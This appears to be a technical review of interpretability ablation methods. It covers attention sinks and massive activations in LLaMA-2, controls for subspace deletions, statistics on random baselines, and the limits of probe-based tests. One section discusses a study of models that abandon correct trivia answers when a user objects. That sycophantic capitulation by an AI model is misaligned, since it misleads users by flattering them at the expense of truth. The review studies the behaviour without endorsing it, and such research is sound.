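But the sweep doesn't support that conclusion. It deleted the band at every token, so it couldn't show which tokens depended on it. It also set the band to zero, which can do damage even when the band carries no information. And, as with any keep-only curve, we can infer little from the poor loss at 19 bands about how many of those 19 matter.

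### Swapping the band between prompts

Cancedda next repeated the sweep, replacing the filtered part of each activation with the corresponding part from another prompt, at the same layer and token position, instead of deleting it. If the last band stored content about the text, this should do serious damage, because each token would receive content from an unrelated text.

The swap changes every position except the first, which has the same state in every prompt. LLaMA-2 starts each text with the same special token, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) show in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the first position's new state at each layer therefore depends only on its own previous state, so it is a fixed function of the first token's embedding.

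With the swap, restoring the last band no longer produced a sudden drop in the loss. Cancedda then applied the original deletion to the first token alone, and the sudden drop returned.

Unlike the deletion, the swap spares the first token and gives the other tokens realistic values instead of zeros. Its result alone could mean that the other tokens need some typical content in the band, though not their own. The second test shows that zeroing the band only at the first token is enough to produce the step. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the step comes mainly from the first token. Deleting the band everywhere except at the first token would complete the comparison by measuring how much damage zeros do at the other positions.

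The results also contradict the idea that the band mainly stores information about the text. The first token comes before any of the text, and in this model its state is the same for every prompt.

The swap test depends on that fixed opening token. Ruscio and colleagues note that Qwen-2.5-3B doesn't add one, so its first position holds whatever word the text starts with. Swapping between two texts would then change the first position too, which would make a step in the resulting curve harder to interpret.

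### Attention sinks

The first token matters because of how attention works. For each token, an attention head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from that token and every earlier one, and turns the resulting scores into weights. A function called softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. If aₛ is the weight on position s, hₛ is the normalised stream there, and W combines the head's value and output matrices, the head adds

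Σ aₛ W hₛ

to the current token's stream. This is a weighted average of contributions from the available tokens.

Many attention heads are useful only in certain contexts. A head that specialises in computer code, for example, is of little use in a paragraph about bears. But its attention weights must still add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. If the head spreads the weight over the paragraph, it copies irrelevant material into the residual stream.

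A trained model can avoid this by letting heads attend to a token that contributes almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues described this behaviour in 2023 and called such a token an attention sink. Suppose ordinary tokens contribute vectors of length 10 and the first token contributes one of length 0.1. If the head puts 95 per cent of its weight on the first token, the total contribution has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6. If it spread all its weight over ordinary tokens, the length could be as large as 10.

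LLaMA-2 fits this description. Cancedda found that its heads copy much less from the first token than from other tokens. What they do copy from it also has little effect on the prediction, as the resulting change in the entropy of the output was one or two orders of magnitude smaller than for other tokens.

### How layer 3 creates the sink

The feed-forward block in layer 3 writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely within the unembedding's last band. It stays there until the final few layers, where other blocks cancel it and write the model's prediction for the start of a text in its place. In the layers between, attention heads that aren't needed can direct their attention to the first token. The curve has its shape because a filter that keeps the first 19 bands preserves 95 per cent of the directions but deletes nearly all of this vector.

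The random filter removes only about 5 per cent of the first token's squared length, so it doesn't match this deletion in size. The two tests on the first token were needed because the comparison alone couldn't show whether the band had a special role or just contained one enormous vector.

A later analysis explains where the vector comes from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced it to the same feed-forward block in LLaMA-2 13B, and worked out the mechanism in detail in the 7B model. For a few output coordinates, the block's response to a normalised input x is roughly

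λ(sᵀx)²

where λ is a very large number and s is a direction that these coordinates share. Most tokens have almost no component along s. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it toward s. The feed-forward block then squares and amplifies the result. Because the coordinates share one trigger, they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions, so the vector always points the same way.

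Normalisation scales this large vector back to an ordinary length, which shrinks the token's other content by the same factor, so that it almost disappears. Later heads therefore receive nearly the same input at the first position whatever token is there, and compute nearly the same key from it. In heads that use the sink, most queries match this key better than the keys of ordinary tokens.

### Keeping the sink and removing something else

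If the last band matters mainly because of the sink, the model should tolerate losing other low-ranked bands as long as it keeps the last one. Cancedda tested this with a filter that keeps the first k bands and the twentieth, and deletes the rest.

With k = 14, the ablation deletes bands 15 to 19, or 1,280 directions. Deleting them after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, so the model can lose a quarter of its directions at that layer and still predict text reasonably well. The original sweep could not have shown this, because it restored the last band only after all the others.

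The deleted bands still matter somewhat, because a rise of 0.27 nats increases perplexity by about 31 per cent, from 11.8 to 15.5. The experiment supports the claim that the model depends less on these bands than the first curve suggested, but it does not show that the model could do without them entirely.

The filtered models' output fits the same explanation. With 10 or 20 per cent of the directions removed, the sink-preserving filter left the text mostly coherent at every layer tested. The double filter often made the model repeat itself. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens. In one example, with 10 per cent removed after layer 3, the double filter produced fragments such as "the 15, the 16, the 15", while the sink-preserving filter produced a normal paragraph about grizzly bears.

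Applying the random filter after layer 3 also broke the output, which kept repeating one question, so that example alone doesn't show that the sink was the cause. But the output began to recover at layer 4 with the random filter, while with the double filter it was still nonsense at layer 10 and beyond. These are individual samples, and the loss curves are stronger evidence.

### Code and other model sizes

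Cancedda repeated the stream-filtering experiments on 117 samples of computer code with 14,641 tokens, and on the 7B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. The models again tolerated large deletions as long as the filter preserved the last band.

In the 7B model, the feed-forward block in layer 1 creates the sink. In the 70B model, the sink forms in two steps, in layers 2 and 8, and the vector lies in the tail of the unembedding but not in the tail of the embedding. The double filter removes only what lies in both tails, so it is a poor test for the 70B model.

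LLaMA-2 7B and 70B also have sinks at more than one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of large vector at the first full stop or line break in the 7B model, and at various punctuation marks and short words in the 70B model. Swapping parts of the stream between texts would remove some of these sinks and put others in the wrong places. The swap test is therefore easiest to interpret in the 13B model, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found these vectors only at the first token.

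Even the 13B model may have weaker sinks elsewhere. Cancedda looked for tokens that received a steady share of attention from later tokens, and found 12,236 cases among 404,748 token-layer combinations. From about layer 13, these tokens had an unusually large component in the last band. Cancedda's February 2024 preprint compared their activations with the first token's, found almost no similarity, and left their role open. The published version compares their keys instead, and finds that these do resemble the first token's. This comparison is better because a head's attention to a token depends on the token's key, not its full activation. Cancedda now considers these tokens likely to be additional sinks.

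### Zero and the mean give opposite answers

Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same vector with a different method. They looked for individual numbers in the stream that were above 100 in absolute value and at least about 1,000 times the median. They called these numbers massive activations. In LLaMA-2 13B they found two, at coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token, averaging about −1,278 and −788. The median absolute value was about 0.4.

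These differ from the outlier coordinates described earlier, which are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 25 such outliers in the 13B model, and neither of the two massive coordinates was among them.

They overwrote the two numbers in the layer where they first appear, then let the model continue. The effect depended entirely on the replacement:

| LLaMA-2 13B | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy on five tasks |
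|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting two numbers of median size to zero had no effect. Zeroing the massive ones raised the loss by about 7 nats, but fixing them at their average barely changed it. In Li and Janson's terms, practically all the damage from zeroing is spoofing. Later layers depend on the numbers being present, but not on how they vary between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare the massive numbers to bias terms, constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input.

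The massive activations and Cancedda's large vector are almost certainly the same thing in two bases. Both appear at the first token of LLaMA-2 13B, in the fourth layer, and disappear near the end of the network. If the two massive activations dominate the vector and keep a fixed ratio, the sink occupies essentially one direction, and Cancedda's last band contains that direction along with 255 others. Removing only that direction at the first token would be a more precise test than removing the whole band.

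This also shows how a mean ablation of the last band could go wrong. With a separate mean for each position, the replacement at the first token would equal the original, and the sink would survive. With a single mean over all positions, in prompts of 33 tokens, the first token would keep only about 3 per cent of its large vector, and every other token would receive the same 3 per cent. Loss could then rise sharply, which would look like evidence of missing content.

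### How general the result is

Zeroing massive activations isn't always catastrophic. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on a much wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The table shows some of their WikiText perplexities.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
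| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting the massive activations to their mean did little or no harm in any model, but setting them to zero caused damage that ranged from enormous to almost none. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. Zeroing tended to do more damage when the activations appeared suddenly in the first layers and then stayed constant, though there were exceptions. One of the models they tested, OLMo-2 7B, had no massive activations that they could find.

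A step like Cancedda's therefore appears only if a sink depends on a large vector that the model can't easily do without, and that vector lies in the unembedding's last band. In other models, that vector might lie elsewhere in the ranking, and the same mechanism would then produce a step at a different point on the curve.

### Sinks without large activations, and the reverse

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs to find which parts of the architecture cause sinks and large activations. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are across a model's heads.

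| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Adjustable gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, without dividing by the length of the whole vector. The model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the standard model but much smaller activations. Training only on predictions late in a text produced activations ten times larger and far fewer sinks. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together in standard models, but neither requires the other.

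The gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's state, so a head with nothing to contribute can set its output close to zero without relying on a sink. Gates with fixed values, or values based only on position, left most of the sinks in place.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results. Adding a gate to the output of attention reduced the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the average of each layer's largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved slightly, from 6.03 to 5.76. Gating the value vectors instead, before the head combines them, reduced the activations almost as much, to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention.

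These experiments didn't filter the unembedding's bands, so they allow only predictions about the step. In a model with adjustable gates on its heads, this mechanism gives little reason to expect a step, because the model has hardly any sink to destroy. In a model trained only on late positions, deleting the last band might remove an even larger vector, but fewer heads would depend on it, so the damage could be smaller.

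Results are harder to predict for the designs that keep sinks but shrink the activations. Later layers must still recognise the first token, but its distinguishing signal no longer dominates the vector and could lie in any of the bands. Filtering might therefore produce a small step, a step at another band or a gradual decline. If a clear step appeared at the last band of a gated model with no sinks, it would need another explanation, and Xu's argument would be a natural place to start.

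## Testing whether the damage is specific

Localising an ability to a subspace requires comparing that subspace's deletion with other deletions and measuring what else the model loses. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) deletes two directions from every layer of several language models and reports that all the models mostly lose the ability to copy from their context, but differ greatly in how much else they lose.

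### Measuring in-context copying

If a story mentions a character called Orla Venn and "Orla" comes up again, a language model will usually predict "Venn" next, even though the name wasn't in its training data. In this behavior, called induction, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the usual mechanism, one attention head records at each position which token came just before. A later head, called an induction head, finds a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. The first step depends on position, because the head has to find the token exactly one place back.

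Wang measures induction with 32 prompts, each made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. The copying score is

G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

Intact GPT-2 small has losses of 12.56 and 0.25 nats, so G is 12.31. The share of copying lost is 1 minus the ratio of the ablated model's G to the intact model's. (Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens costs log 50,000, or 10.8 nats. The intact model does worse than that on the first block because it expects ordinary text and gives most random tokens a very low probability.)

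### Finding the two directions

The directions come from a map of which components can pass information to which. If one component writes to the stream through a matrix W and a later one reads from it through R, their coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is high when the directions that the first component writes to most strongly are the ones that the second amplifies most. With randomly oriented components, C² would average 1/d.

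To score a single direction v, Wang treats it as a writer and adds up its squared couplings with all the matrices that attention heads use to read or write, and with those at the model's input and output. Let X be any of these matrices, oriented so that its columns lie in the stream. The total is

vᵀSv, where S = Σ XXᵀ/‖X‖²

The eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that these matrices use most overall. Dividing by ‖X‖² gives each matrix equal weight. The calculation is PCA with S in place of the covariance matrix, so Wang calls it reader-writer PCA.

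Of the top ten eigenvectors, Wang keeps the two most positional, those with the highest ratio of coupling with the positional signal to coupling with the token embedding. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, so this ratio comes directly from its weights. The Pythia models add position information when they compute attention, so Wang gets their positional signal by running random tokens through the network and averaging the middle layer's residual stream at each position. For these models, the final choice therefore depends on activations as well as weights.

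In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions selected as positional removed 95.8 per cent of copying, while deleting the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues removed only 46 per cent.

### Copying lost and off-target loss

Wang sets the stream's components along the two directions to zero at the input of every layer and again before the unembedding. Wang measures off-target loss on a sample of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The comparison includes the top two principal components of the activations, the two largest outlier coordinates, the top two components of the positional signal alone, and random planes.

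| Two directions deleted | GPT-2 small: copying lost | GPT-2 small: off-target loss (nats) | Pythia-6.9B: copying lost | Pythia-6.9B: off-target loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader-writer PCA | 92.3% | +1.6 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| Activation PCA | 87.4% | +7.0 | 84.5% | +8.2 |
| Outlier coordinates | 57.5% | +4.2 | 36.5% | +8.4 |
| Positional PCA | 31.3% | +0.4 | 68.1% | +9.3 |
| Random (median of five) | 0.2% | +0.1 | 0.2% | +0.0 |

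The GPT-2 result is fairly good evidence of specificity. Ablating the reader-writer PCA directions reduces copying slightly more than ablating the activation PCA directions, but it multiplies perplexity on ordinary text by about 5 instead of 1,100. The greater harm to copying isn't just due to removing more variance, because the top two activation principal components have the most variance of any pair of directions in the middle layer, where Wang computed them.

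Still, an increase of 1.6 nats is substantial. We would expect losing induction to cause some of it, since ordinary text repeats names and phrases. Another experiment in the same study shows roughly how much. Wang grouped GPT-2 small's attention heads by their couplings and found that one group of 30 contained all five of the model's main induction heads. Fixing this group's outputs at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of copying and raised the loss on the same text by only 0.51 nats.

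The model can therefore lose nearly all its copying with about half a nat of damage, which suggests that most of the 1.6 nats comes from damage to something else. The choice of replacement value may explain part of the difference, since Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages but set the two stream directions to zero.

### Why the Pythia result is weaker

In Pythia-6.9B, ablation raises the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats in this model too, so the ablated model predicts no better than a uniform guess if the intact model's loss on these texts is at least 2.2 nats. The intact loss is probably near 2.2 nats. LLaMA-2 13B, a larger model, had a loss of 2.47 nats on Cancedda's short web prompts, although it splits text into different tokens.

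A model that has lost all its abilities will also score as having lost induction. If a deletion made the model guess uniformly, its loss would be 10.8 nats on both blocks, so G would be zero and the copying score would show a 100 per cent loss of copying.

To show that copying really stops, Wang reports the losses on the two blocks separately:

| Two directions deleted | GPT-2 small: first block / second block | Pythia-6.9B: first block / second block |
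|---|---|---|
| None | 12.56 / 0.25 | 12.76 / 0.34 |
| Reader-writer PCA | 12.84 / 11.89 | 16.78 / 15.47 |
| Activation PCA | 18.40 / 16.84 | 13.79 / 11.87 |
| Outlier coordinates | 18.44 / 13.20 | 14.24 / 6.36 |
| Positional PCA | 12.60 / 4.14 | 13.57 / 9.61 |

After the reader-writer deletion, the second-block loss rises almost to the level of the first, and Wang takes this to mean that copying was abolished. The figures rule out the explanation that G fell because the first block became easier, but they don't show whether the model lost only induction or most of its other abilities as well. The first block consists of random tokens, so even an intact model can't use grammar to predict them, and a model that has lost its grammar needn't do any worse.

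Wang also treats the 5.8-nat rise in first-block loss from activation PCA in GPT-2 as a sign of general damage. By the same standard, reader-writer PCA does more general damage than activation PCA in Pythia-6.9B, where it raises first-block loss by 4.0 nats, compared with 1.0 for activation PCA.

Some evidence from deleting the outlier coordinates supports Wang's view. In Pythia-6.9B, this deletion raises the loss on ordinary text by 8.4 nats, but nearly two-thirds of the copying score remains. Severe damage to ordinary prediction therefore doesn't necessarily abolish copying, and copying seems to depend more on the reader-writer plane than on the outlier coordinates. But a deletion that also destroys most ordinary prediction can't show that the plane is selective for copying.

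The geometry may explain why the models differ. In GPT-2 small, the reader-writer plane overlaps little with the activation-PCA plane, and the closest pair of directions, one from each, has a cosine of 0.29. In Pythia-6.9B that cosine is 0.83, and it is 0.84 when the outlier coordinates replace the activation-PCA plane. The Pythia reader-writer plane therefore probably includes much of a direction with very large activations, and zeroing it could break the model as zeroing the massive activations broke LLaMA-2. Repeating the deletion with an average instead of zero, and leaving the first token untouched, would show how much of the 8.6 nats comes from zeroing these large activations.

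The other models follow the same pattern. The off-target loss was 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. The copying score is hard to interpret in Pythia-160m. The intact model's loss on the repeated block is 9.79 nats, only about 1 nat better than uniform guessing, and G is large mainly because the loss on the first block is 28.15 nats.

### A model that random deletions break

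Wang left a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, out of the comparison because deleting random planes removed 60 to 98 per cent of its copying. Without this random control, almost any plane in GPT-Neo would have looked essential for induction. The exclusion is reasonable, since no chosen plane could stand out from the random ones, but it limits the comparison to models that can lose two random directions without much harm.

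A single dimension holds 43 per cent of the variance in GPT-Neo's stream, which may explain the model's fragility. Suppose one coordinate of an activation has the value 1,000 and the other 767 have a combined length of 30. A random direction v typically has an entry of about 1/√768, or 0.036, at the large coordinate. Deleting v then subtracts a vector of length about 36, almost all of which lies in the other coordinates. This barely changes the large value, but it changes the other coordinates by more than their original combined length. The same thing happened in the earlier (c, 0) example, where deleting a diagonal direction changed a value that had been zero.

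### Same-rank controls and preserving the mean

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) combined several controls. They trained small one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common, and tested whether both languages rely on the same part of the residual stream.

For each language, they averaged the activations over all training problems with the same answer. The top eight principal components of these 113 averages formed the language's answer subspace, in a stream 128 wide. They then deleted one language's answer subspace while the model solved new problems in the other language:

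x′ = x − BBᵀ(x − μ)

The columns of B span the subspace from the first language, and μ is the average activation in the language being tested. If activations along some direction in B average 5 in one language and −5 in the other, using the wrong language's average would shift the mean by 10, and accuracy might fall because of that shift. With the tested language's own average, the ablation removes only what differs between problems along the directions in B.

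They trained some models on addition alone and others on both addition and finding the larger of two numbers. The table shows the average drop in addition accuracy, over 20 models of each kind, after deleting directions from the final residual stream.

| Subspace deleted | Trained on addition only | Trained on addition and maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 99.2 points | 98.4 points |
| Other language | 98.9 points | 97.9 points |
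| Separately trained model | 0.1 points | 22.9 points |
| Random, same rank | 0.1 points | 23.4 points |

In the addition-only models, random deletions do almost nothing, so nearly all the damage depends on which eight dimensions the researchers delete. In the other group, deleting eight random dimensions lowers the score by about 23 points on average, with a standard deviation of 21 points between models. Deleting the other language's subspace still does far more damage, but part of the 97.9-point fall would result from deleting any eight dimensions. A random control from one model is therefore a poor baseline for another, even when the two have the same architecture.

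The damage from deleting a language's own subspace is expected, because the researchers chose that subspace to contain the differences between answers. It serves as a positive control, confirming that the procedure can do damage when it should. The result for the other language is more informative, because the researchers didn't use that language's problems to choose B.

Deleting the subspace from a separately trained model adds little to the random control. Riemenschneider and Frank included this test to check whether directions from any model that solves the task would do the same damage. But separate training runs end up in different bases, as McCann found for Pythia-70m, so without alignment the other model's subspace is effectively another random one. In the addition-only models, the average overlap between answer subspaces from different runs was 0.216, compared with 0.211 for random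 subspaces. Rotating the other model's subspace into the first model's basis before the deletion would instead test whether the two models organise their answers in the same way.

### Matching how far the activations move

Same-rank controls don't rule out that a deletion may do more damage simply because it moves the activations further. In the bilingual models, a random eight-dimensional subspace accounts on average for 8/128, or 6.25 per cent, of the squared distance between an activation and the mean, while an answer subspace probably accounts for much more.

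A better control matches both rank and removed length. Suppose the activations have variance λ along the target direction. After setting that direction aside, we run PCA on the rest of the stream and choose two components, a and b, with variances above and below λ. The activations are uncorrelated along a and b, so their variance along cos θ · a + sin θ · b is

λₐ cos² θ + λ_b sin² θ

and it equals λ when

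cos² θ = (λ − λ_b) / (λₐ − λ_b)

For example, if λ is 10 and the two components have variances of 100 and 1, then cos² θ is 9/99 and θ is about 72 degrees. Deleting this control direction moves the activations as far, on average, as deleting the target. For a subspace of rank k, we repeat the calculation with k separate pairs. If the deletion replaces values with zero instead of their mean, we have to use mean squares instead of variances and an uncentred PCA.

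The variances match only at the layer where we measured them. Some controls will also do damage, because high-variance directions may have functions of their own, so it is best to draw many pairs and report the full range of results.

Another option is to remove only part of the target component. If the target direction holds 4 per cent of the activations' squared length and a random direction holds 0.04 per cent, removing a tenth of the target component moves the activations as far as removing the whole random component. If the partial deletion still does more damage than the random one, the size of the disturbance can't explain the difference. If it does no damage, the result is inconclusive, because nine-tenths of the target component is still there.

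### Fitting on one half and testing on the other

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) examines why Llama-3.3-70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering a mildly uncomfortable request, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model did so on 42 of 100 prompts. To guard against overfitting, the paper fits a direction for this habit on one set of prompts and tests it on another.

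Jalal-Kamali computed a difference-of-means direction from half the prompts and deleted it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half. The two halves then swapped roles. The table gives the number of clarifying questions.

| Deletion | First test (50 prompts) | Second test (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction | 19 | 23 |

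In the first test, 14 prompts stopped producing a clarifying question and two started. If the deletion had no consistent effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.004. In the second test, all 18 changes went the same way. Under the same assumption, the probability of that would be 2/2¹⁸, or about 0.000008.

The two halves also produced similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82. In a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions, unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value. A direction can classify new examples well and still depend heavily on which examples were used to fit it. A regularised regression separated the two kinds of response on new prompts about as well as the difference of means did, but its directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29.

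Jalal-Kamali took the direction from layer 40 because it lay in a range where probes predicted the response well, and those probes used both halves of the 100 prompts. This probably matters little given the size of the effect, but a strict split would require choosing the layer on the fitting half alone.

The random control is much weaker than the split. Jalal-Kamali describes the random direction as having equal norm, but ablation removes the same component of the activation whatever the direction's length. At layer 40 the stream has a typical length of 12.1, so its component along a random direction is about 12.1/√8,192, or 0.13. In a separate experiment, adding 3 units along the fitted direction raised the rate of clarifying questions only from 40 to 50 per cent. A change of 0.13 units may be too small to alter the behaviour, whatever its direction, so the random control doesn't rule out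 the size of the disturbance as an explanation.

Jalal-Kamali points out that the random deletion changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first test and 44 in the second. This shows that the deletion had some effect, but not that the effect was large. The model always picked its most probable next token, so when two tokens were almost tied, a tiny numerical change could switch which one it picked and alter the rest of the response.

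### Deleting a direction that failed validation

A random direction hasn't gone through the same selection as a fitted one, so the two differ in more than content. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, therefore also deleted a fitted direction that had failed a validation test. They were studying how a model responds when a user objects to its correct answer to a trivia question, and they call a switch to a wrong answer a flip.

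For each model, they computed the difference-of-means direction from kept answers to flips, comparing only responses to the same question. They then measured the direction's AUROC on questions they hadn't used to fit it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flip lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen kept answer, so 0.5 is chance. To pass, a direction had to score at least 0.70 and beat a threshold from shuffled labels. They made the deletions at every layer, using separate questions.

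| Model | AUROC | Validation | Flip rate before deletion | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the direction in Qwen2.5-7B helps cause flips, and that how well a direction does in validation predicts whether deleting it has an effect. They take the result for the failed direction as evidence that the change in behaviour depends on which direction is deleted.

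The data don't support that reading very well. The interval for the failed direction includes −4.8, so a reduction as large as the one in the 7B model is possible. The two changes differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 2.7 if we treat the estimates as independent and roughly normal. The failed direction also comes from a different and much smaller model, so even a clear difference could be due to the models instead of the directions. The claim about validation scores is based on only three models.

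A stronger version would delete a failed direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself. Shuffling the labels and repeating the fit is one way to get such a direction. Averages of randomly assigned groups differ most where the activations vary most, so these directions tend to have high variance. Deleting one should remove a length closer to the target's than deleting a random direction would.

The study also describes five measurement problems that can create or hide differences of this size:

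- **Numerical precision.** Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed more than one outcome label in ten.
- **Definition of the outcome.** Counting withdrawn answers as flips reversed one comparison between two kinds of objection in Qwen2.5-1.5B.
- **Wording.** Some objections led models to respond to the framing instead of the question. Told that its friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends. Between 50 and 99 per cent of apparent withdrawals were of this kind.
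- **Software.** The program needed for deletions made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13 per cent of responses, even with nothing deleted, compared with under 1 per cent in the program for ordinary runs.
- **Thresholds.** The mean plus two standard deviations was a poor cutoff for scores of individual attention heads, because the scores from shuffled labels had heavy tails.

The precision and software problems can affect any ablation, so the intact and ablated runs should use the same program and precision, as they did here. Otherwise a difference of 5 points might come from the arithmetic rather than the ablation.

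The deletion can also change the model's first answer, before the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil compared flip rates only on questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the deletion. This keeps the comparison fair but excludes questions the model can no longer answer correctly. Comparing first-answer accuracy with and without the deletion would be a useful way to measure off-target damage.

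### How many random draws are enough

Suppose a researcher deletes a chosen subspace and m random ones, and b of the random deletions do at least as much damage as the chosen one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the chosen subspace were no different from m random ones, each of the m + 1 subspaces would be equally likely to do the most damage. With five random draws, the chosen one would do the most damage one time in six by chance, so p can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Jalal-Kamali used this kind of estimate for the probes, whose accuracy at many layers beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

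Testing more prompts makes the estimated damage from each subspace more precise, but the researcher still has only five examples of the damage from removing a random subspace. The small p-values in Jalal-Kamali's deletion experiment show that deleting the fitted direction changed the model's behaviour. Each test used only one random direction, so the p-values give little evidence about how unusual that change is among directions in general.

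Wang reports the median result for five random planes. A median can obscure one random choice that does much more damage than the others, as Wang's experiments with attention heads show. Fixing the outputs of 24 heads from the induction group removed 13.5 per cent of GPT-2 small's copying. The median for five matched random sets was 5.6 per cent, but fixing one of those sets removed 36.1 per cent.

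Testing several models can make up for using few random planes in each. The probability that a chosen plane would by chance do more damage than all five random planes in each of six independent models is (1/6)⁶, or about 1 in 47,000. Models from the same family aren't fully independent, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker. Riemenschneider and Frank also used five random subspaces per model, but repeated the comparison in 20 models trained from different starting points.

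A researcher can also argue from the size of the gap. In GPT-2 small, 92.3 per cent is so far from a typical random result of 0.2 per cent that a random plane is an implausible explanation, whatever the formal limit on p. This argument assumes that random planes rarely do much damage in the model, which five draws can't establish. Each additional draw only requires running the same test again, with no new fitting, so 19 or more draws are practical in most studies that measure loss on a fixed set of texts.

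## Why a damaging deletion does not locate a function, and a harmless one does not clear it

Controls can show that deleting a subspace does unusual damage, but not what the model uses that subspace for. The model may also use a subspace even if deleting it does no harm. A model with only two directions can show this.

Suppose the model writes a number s along each of two directions, so the stream is x = (s, s), and outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂. If s is 3, the sum is 6. Deleting either direction leaves a sum of 3 and the same output. Deleting both leaves 0, and the output no longer depends on s. A researcher who tested the directions one at a time would conclude that the model needs neither, although s is stored only in those two.

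The result also depends on the choice of basis. The two copies vary together along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, so deleting that one direction removes both and turns (3, 3) into (0, 0). PCA would find the diagonal because all the variance lies along it. Two copies in the same vector therefore look dispensable only in a basis that separates them. Changing the basis doesn't help if the second copy is at another token, or if a later layer can compute s again.

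### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that deleting a probe's direction can't test whether a model needs what the probe reads. Suppose the stream holds a label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one trained on the edited activations reads y from the second coordinate. The model fails at its task if later layers read the first coordinate and is unaffected if they read the second, even though y is still in the stream in both cases.

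Jiang tested this on small four-layer models with streams 128 wide. Some were transformers, and others used designs such as Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state. The models learned three tasks:

- parity, or whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far
- the running product of a series of permutations
- the current nesting depth in a string of brackets.

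After deleting each probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, the deletion lowered the models' accuracy by close to a third, even though new probes could still recover the depth. On the other two tasks, it lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent.

Jiang concludes that neither a large nor a small drop in performance shows whether the model needed the label. This is right about the label, but a large drop is still evidence that the model needs the deleted direction for something.

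The problem also lies more with probe directions than with single directions in general. Deleting the difference-of-means direction gives two groups the same average activation, and then no logistic-regression probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A probe's loss is a convex function of its score, wᵀx + b, so its average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Both groups now have the same average score, so a probe that gave every activation that score would do at least as well. Erasing a two-valued variable such as parity from linear probes therefore requires deleting one direction, and a variable with K values requires at most K − 1. This guarantee covers only the data used to compute the averages.

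### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Jiang's own remedy is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020:

1. Train a probe and delete its direction from the stored activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
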